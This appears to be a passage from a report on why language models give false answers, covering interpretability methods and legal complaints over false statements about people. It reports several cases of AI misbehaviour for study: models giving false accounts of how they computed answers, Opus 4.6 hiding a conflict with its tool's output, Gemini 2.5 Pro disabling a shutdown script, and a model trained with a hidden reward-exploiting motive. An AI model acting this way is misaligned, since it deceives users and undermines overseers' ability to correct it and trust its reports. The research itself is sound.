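A model may also produce a false answer while its activations contain evidence of the true one. Calderon and colleagues found that large models often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the missing answers inside smaller models, giving 500 PopQA questions to eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On 72 to 85 per cent of the questions, the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top prediction.

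For each of these failures, they tried to decode the correct token from the middle layers. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final activations into token scores. A second decoder corrects for somewhat different representations of information in the middle and last layers. The third is a probe trained to pick out correct answers. The correct token counted as decodable only if it scored higher than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other places for a question about a birthplace.

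| Decoder | Failures in which the correct token was decodable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Corrected logit lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real decoders at once | 10–16% |

The probe trained on random labels shows how often a token passes the test by chance. The properly trained probe beat it by 14 to 21 percentage points, and that margin is a more cautious estimate of how often the activations held real evidence of the answer. The decoders also disagreed about many questions, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model had the right answer inside in any one failure.

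The researchers then raised the correct token's support in the final activations to the level typical of questions the model got right. The correct token then ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never had this effect. The method cannot correct a chatbot, because it requires the right answer in advance. It also fixed only the first token of the answer. When the models continued from there, the full answer was correct in 31 to 38 per cent of the failures. In five Qwen3 models tested separately, the share of failures in which the correct first token ranked first ranged from 47 per cent in the smallest model to 85 per cent in the largest.

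Decodable answers were somewhat harder to recover than undecodable ones, though one might expect them to be easier. When the researchers paired decodable and undecodable failures in which the correct token was about equally far behind, the decodable ones recovered less often in all eight models. Evidence of the right answer in the middle layers is therefore a poor guide to how close the model came to giving it.

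In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the model's average final activations already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and tokens common in ordinary text tended to have higher average scores. But removing the direction associated with frequency put the right token first in only 2 to 5 per cent of failures, and weak support for the correct answer was the bigger problem.

That support can depend on trivial details of the prompt. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one format that produced the right answer and another that failed, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". They then copied activations from the successful version into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This made the correct token the model's top prediction in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the activations came from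 a different question.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original code mistakenly processed the final activations twice. Ruscio and Thompson corrected it and withdrew their claim that models fall into two groups, some with too little support for the right answer and others with too much for a competing one.

### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. We can't infer from the Karpathy error alone what share of Claude's false answers begin with a familiar name.

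The method has most trouble with the subjects that models most often get wrong. The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure people and concepts, and error nodes then dominate the graph. The method is also poor at explaining why a model did not do something, such as decline to answer, because the graph normally leaves out inactive features. The researchers found the "known answer" mechanism by comparing two nearly identical prompts, but a suitable pair is not always available.

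The graph also doesn't explain attention patterns. It takes them as given, so it can show that a model drew on the right part of a prompt but not why. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, it may show that attention went to option B without explaining how the network selected that option. Ferrando and colleagues' work on attention heads explains a little of this for names, in much smaller models.

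Each graph also explains only one token. Researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and interpreting a single graph could take more than an hour. Current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and an error could begin anywhere in that reasoning. The evidence about familiar names comes from models released in 2024 and from short questions about people, films, cities, songs and papers. It does not cover miscounted letters or real sources cited for claims they do not contain.

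Language models can now help interpret attribution graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a model descriptions of the features in a graph and had it form the groups that people used to form by hand. On questions about capitals that need an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 cases. The researchers then processed 1,000 graphs automatically and had a model flag the interesting ones for people to check. This makes it practical to examine many more model errors, but the graphs still contain error nodes and don't explain attention.

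## Translating a model's internal state into words

Asking a model how it reached an answer is the quickest way to find out, but the reply may be false too. In the March 2025 study that traced the Karpathy error, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the traced computation showed no sign that the network had calculated the cosine in any other way. When the prompt included a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from it to choose an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

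The model also gave a false account of how it did an easy sum. It correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but when the researchers asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The trace showed that it had used two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the total and the other finding its last digit.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can also be a hallucination. Training gives little reason to expect an accurate one, because the corpus presumably contains many worked sums by people who carried the 1 or used a calculator. So a model asked how it added two numbers is likely to describe one of those methods, whatever the network computed.

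Models' self-reports sometimes have a basis. In October 2025 Anthropic published evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. Researchers added a pattern for a chosen concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes name the concept. The researchers could check the report because they knew which concept they had added. Someone who asks a chatbot why it gave a particular birthday has no known internal state to compare with the reply.

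### A description that a second network must decode

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that reads a model's activations directly instead of asking the model about them. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses data and one that restores it. Sparse autoencoders compress activations into a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, compress them into ordinary sentences. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged, and training works like this:

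1. The researchers run a text through the model and record its activations at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of one token in a prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the original.
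4. A program compares the two lists. The closer they are, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

If *h* is the original list and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, the basic reward is

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which is minus the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The verbalizer trains on this reward by reinforcement learning, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. To measure progress, the researchers compare the reconstruction with a crude guess that always gives the average activation:

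variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of the guess).

If the guess has an average error of 0.5 and the reconstruction 0.15, the result is 0.7. The finished networks reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, because it had never received activations as input. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off, and began by training both copies on these summaries. They acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases, since the verbalizer starts out imitating one model's guesses about how another works.

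The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor restores the numbers. As in pretraining, no label marks a statement as true or false. Two networks trained together could develop a private code that humans can't read. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished system for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words, though what the descriptions said could still be false.

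### Tests on three Claude models

The researchers trained separate pairs of networks for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested them on five tasks for which they could work out beforehand what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. For all three models, the descriptions recovered more of this information as training went on, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on one classification task rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model with access to the full conversation would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that this method is needed to get it.

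Another test checked whether a description captures something that affects the output. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its internal state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at that point.

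When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. When the researchers instead replaced the activations with the reconstruction from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The description had evidently captured only part of what determined the rhyme.

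The hardest test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. It had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind these odd habits without access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent with other tools. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the motive.

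### False details in the descriptions

The verbalizer also produces false details. One of its descriptions of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable statements in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the source text. A substantial share were false, and in their tests that share stayed roughly level throughout training.

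Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Errors like this may persist because they do little harm to the reconstruction. Even the wrong chronicle helps the reconstructor place the text in Korean history. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false statement on the right subject harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false statements.

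Repetition was a more useful sign, because statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and distrust details that appear only once. Like semantic entropy, this check probably misses errors that recur consistently.

All these comparisons concern the text the model received, which anyone can read. A statement about what the model was planning or expecting can't be checked against a text in this way. The verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer something likely from the activations, then describe it as if the activations contained it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box because they cannot tell which part of an activation led to which words.

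Omissions from the descriptions are also hard to interpret. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own text did. The researchers generated descriptions for only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions for tokens next to the written suspicion left it out. Describing every token in a 10,000-token response would take about 5 million tokens of text.

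Versions of the verbalizer that answer specific questions about an activation can be even more misleading. When the researchers asked one why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a false and unrelated story about memorable brand names. They found these fabrications harder to spot than those in unprompted descriptions, because the network can build a plausible answer around the question.

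### An answer that ignored the calculator

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one example, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have wrongly assumed that the answer came from the tool.

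The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the network represented the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked the descriptions independently with attribution graphs. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and the final answer depended more on this early result than on the tool's output.

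This explains much about one answer, but not why training had inclined the model to favour its own result or why the model did not mention the conflict.

The descriptions also helped the researchers find a cause in the training data when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. These examples would have been hard to find by searching for matching phrases without a hint of what to look for.

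Such independent checks are necessary because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, can do this for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found apparent responses to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as Ruscio and Thompson did when they trained a probe on random labels.

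### Two laboratories change course

In April 2025 Amodei wrote about the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. By the end of 2026 two leading teams in the field had dropped complete explanation as their main goal.

Google DeepMind's team was the first to announce a change in approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that completely reverse-engineering networks still seems far out of reach, but that very incomplete understanding has produced useful results. They now choose a safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

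Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more from practical tests, though the results were often disappointing. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had been looking for, such as the signals for known and unknown names.

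An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates what the team means by simple methods. While solving mathematics problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers were able to test this explanation without examining any activations. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

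The team's complaint about reconstruction error also applies to natural language autoencoders. A score of 0.7 does not show whether the missing 0.3 is noise or the reason for a false answer. The hidden-motive test is better evidence, and Nanda and colleagues cited an earlier version of it as a good way to measure understanding.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained Anthropic's change of priorities. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on translating activations into text is progressing. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

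Lindsey also argues that developers increasingly need to examine activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and cannot wait for a complete theory.

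### The case for continuing

Neither team has said that complete explanation is impossible. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep working towards it, but disagree among themselves about how many. In the comments on their post, one critic objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely uses within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be right, but reply that open-ended research already attracts more people than its results warrant, because researchers enjoy it.

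*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), concludes that researchers must solve many problems before most of the field's benefits arrive. This conclusion can be used to argue for continuing the research or for not waiting for its results.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that practical tests favour whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. By this argument, natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as practical tools. The criticism of them as explanations has some force, since nobody can trace a description to particular parts of an activation. But the claim that they fail as practical tools goes too far, because the descriptions did help the agent find the hidden motive.

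The best new evidence for continuing this research came in November 2026, from work on single neurons. If researchers can interpret what individual neurons do, they can study the model directly instead of the imperfect imitation that circuit tracing relies on. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more probable.

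Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread widely through a network.

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reached similar conclusions. Cammarata argues that much earlier evidence for tangled neurons came from design faults in an old image-recognition network. After ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model needs few of its neurons for any one token. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping only the 320 most active of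 the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts raised the prediction penalty by just 2.9 per cent.

That result came from one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

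Even at 320 neurons per layer, a 40-layer network would use 12,800 neurons for a single token and more than a million neuron activations for a 100-token answer, not counting attention. A person could not follow that many, even with a correct label for each. Labels also have to work on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and would like to see results for nonsense text and newly invented patterns.

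Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So neurons may be easier to understand than researchers assumed, even if they aren't yet the best tool for every task.

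### How much of one false answer can be explained

The theory of singleton facts explains why a model tends to invent birthdays. To find out why it gave 3 March as one little-known researcher's birthday, a developer could describe in words the activations just before the date, trace whether a familiar name had turned off the signal to abstain, and search the training data for the date. These checks might show why the model answered instead of abstaining, but they might not explain why it gave that date if the network had assigned it only a slightly higher probability than hundreds of others.

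Fully explaining a large language model would require predicting which people it would invent birthdays for, and saying why. Nobody can do this yet.

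## Legal demands to correct and explain a false answer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also falsely stated that he had tried to murder a third son and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

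The Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March. European data protection law gives people a right to correct false information about themselves and to learn where it came from, even if no one can explain how a network produced it. The law also applies in Norway, which is outside the EU but in the European Economic Area.

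### True details in a false story

Some of the details were right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb calls the age gap between the two boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. These details could have come from the training text or been lucky guesses. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, but also guessing the number and sex of his children would take more luck. The Decoder reports that the origin of these details remains unclear, as does the reason for the murder story. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, noyb searched newspaper archives for a real case behind the story and found none.

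The answer began with the claim that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event". After that opening, the model was probably much more likely to produce the details of a crime report than those of an ordinary life. This could explain how one false sentence led to a whole story, but not why the model produced that sentence about Holmen.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. After the group went to the regulator, the company told reporters that it was still reviewing his case and was looking for ways to make its models more accurate. In its complaint, the group asks Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. The group also asks for a limit on the use of his data during the investigation and suggests a fine.

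By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when someone asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that the incorrect data may still be in the model. But if the model put the story together from general patterns, it may never have stored a false record about Holmen. The parameters that once made the story probable remain, and without web search the model might produce the same story again or a different one.

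### A date of birth that OpenAI could not correct

The group filed an earlier complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024 over a much less damaging error. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies him as Max Schrems, the group's founder. Birthdays are typical of the arbitrary facts that models tend to invent.

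Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. The company replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too. Schrems had also asked for a copy of the data OpenAI held about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company disclosed nothing about the data, their sources or who had received them. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's case history, records that OpenAI sent him a further reply that June, which noyb still considered incomplete.

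Both complaints rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lawmakers wrote with organised records in mind. Three of its duties are much easier to carry out with a database than with a language model:

| Duty | With a customer database | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 5): keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors | Check each record against a reliable source | Test how often answers are wrong, since nobody can check every possible answer in advance |
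| Access (Article 15): give people their data and any available information about the source | Find the person's record and copy it | Search an unsorted corpus for a name that several people may share |
| Rectification (Article 16): correct inaccurate data on request | Change one entry | Train the model further, or block or replace the answer |

OpenAI explained its difficulties to four Canadian regulators, who enforce similar duties under their own laws. Their report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), accepts that ChatGPT's answers do not come from an easily corrected database of facts. The company said that each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any one piece of data spreads through billions of parameters. It has no record of which data changed which parameters, and it considers reversing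 the training infeasible at present.

OpenAI therefore handles a request for correction in stages:

1. It checks that the information relates to the person making the request and to nobody else.
2. It tests whether the model produces the false statement.
3. It weighs the circumstances, including whether the person is a public figure, and may fine-tune the model to correct the error.
4. If it cannot correct the error, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering prompts, or displaying answers, that contain them.

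Someone with a common name may fail at the first stage because they cannot prove that a statement is about them. OpenAI then neither corrects nor blocks the statement.

Fine-tuning can also fail when the model has made up the false answer. If a model is guessing a birthday among 365 dates, training it never to answer "3 March" would remove one wrong date and leave 363 others. Developers would have to teach it the true date, which adds personal data to the model, or train it to decline to answer. They would also have to check that the change worked for other wordings of the question.

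OpenAI has developed better options since it answered Schrems. It told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. After a request for correction, it can also prompt the model to search the web whenever someone asks about that person. Canada's federal commissioner accepted these measures as an adequate way to correct answers. However, web search helps little if there is no accurate information about the person online.

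The regulators also asked how accurate ChatGPT was about people. OpenAI had never measured this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models under investigation, which it has since retired. In a later test without web search, its models correctly answered between 15.5 and 70 per cent of questions about people. On a different test, which counts false claims in short biographies, the company reports a hallucination rate of 3.7 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 1.0 per cent when the model could search. Those biographies were of notable people, so the rates are poor estimates of how often a model would make false claims about someone like Holmen.

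No regulator has required perfect accuracy. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step", and Canada's federal law requires as much accuracy as is necessary for the purpose. In May 2024 a task force of European regulators found that OpenAI's efforts at transparency helped people avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but did not satisfy the duty of accuracy, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. That finding predates the newer search and blocking tools.

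### Whether a model contains personal data

noyb objects that a blocklist only hides false information, which OpenAI continues to process internally. That objection assumes that the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about this.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. On this view, the parameters represent only statistical relations between fragments of text, and none refers to a particular person. People could then use their rights of access and correction against what a chatbot outputs, but not against the model itself. A company would have to stop the false answer but could leave the parameters unchanged.

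The European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate their work, did not accept this as a general rule. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* records that the Board adopted its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for guidance. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes the Board's conclusion that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so regulators have to examine each model. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog clarifies privacy rules for artificial intelligence models*, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. The Board notes that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody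 designed the model to reveal it.

The Board's position fits the technical evidence better. A model that gives Albert Einstein's birthday correctly every time must contain the date in some form, even though no single parameter represents it. Similarly, a compressed file can contain a date that is unreadable until software decompresses it. Hamburg's argument is stronger for facts that a model cannot reliably reproduce.

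Neither position was designed for Holmen's case. The Board's test is about extracting personal data that a company used in training, and the murder story was probably never in the training text. It is therefore unclear whether an invented statement is personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), considers this harder than the question of accuracy and answers that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT's answer gave Holmen's full name and home town and read like a news report, so it would seem to count as factual. Hamburg's view would also let Holmen object to the output. The main dispute is therefore over the request for fine-tuning, because OpenAI could stop the answer without changing the model.

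The Irish Data Protection Commission could settle this, but it has not yet ruled on either complaint. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. The complainants' group, noyb, had tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway, arguing that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and that OpenAI made its decisions about ChatGPT in the United States. But by June 2025 the Irish authority was leading the case. In about November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending. The birthday complaint, which the Austrian authority first tried to settle by conciliation, was pending after 29 months, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*.

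Meanwhile, Ireland's Data Protection Commission has published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI products. It has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The report covers voluntary talks with companies before they launch products, so it offers little guidance on how the Commission will decide complaints about false answers.

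### What a summary of the training text can explain

A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, companies must name the main data collections and the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top 10 per cent of the domains they collected from. They must also state whether they used licensed material, users' conversations or text generated by other models.

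The summary mainly helps copyright holders and others find out whether a company may have used their material. It cannot explain an individual answer. If OpenAI listed a Norwegian newspaper's website, for example, Holmen would learn that the company had collected text from it, but not which articles, whether any mentioned him, or whether they had affected the answer. Even the articles might contain no source for a story the model invented.

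Neither a more detailed summary nor a rule that companies may train only on accurate text would solve this. In its consultation response *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, reports a large developer's argument that nobody could verify all the personal data in a training set, because no complete record of the truth exists to check it against. Even a model trained only on accurate text could still invent facts about things the text leaves out.

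The Canadian regulators had a similar dispute with OpenAI over its sources. OpenAI objected that giving more detail would be a heavy burden and do little to help people use their privacy rights. The regulators agreed that it did not have to list every source, but wanted a clear overview of the main kinds of content. OpenAI agreed to explain its sources more fully in plain language, including its use of blogs and other public posts.

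The same regulators expect developers to make a model's outputs traceable and explainable, or to tell users that they cannot. They noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called ChatGPT a black box, and found that the company had not made this clear enough to users. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit, but a chatbot's description of a person is not normally such a decision.

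### Liability without an explanation

If a company is responsible for whatever it publishes, a person harmed by a false answer may not need to establish what the model contains. A Munich court took this approach in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court held the summaries to be Google's own words, so the company is directly liable for false claims in them.

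Search engines have usually had some protection from liability because they display text that other people wrote. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), the court decided that this protection does not cover a summary that Google's system writes itself. The publishers therefore did not have to find a false record in a model or trace the claim to a document. The ruling also concerned a product built on web search, and OpenAI presents web search as a remedy for false statements about people.

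Stanciuc writes that the ruling, if it holds, could affect every AI service that answers questions. Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal, and a decision by one German regional court does not bind courts elsewhere. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) describes the ruling as particularly important because there are still few rulings on such questions. If higher courts uphold it, companies will have a strong financial reason to make models abstain from uncertain claims about people, even if nobody can explain why a model makes such claims.

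Courts also hold users responsible for false answers they pass on. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings that cited 15 non-existent cases. It also reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.
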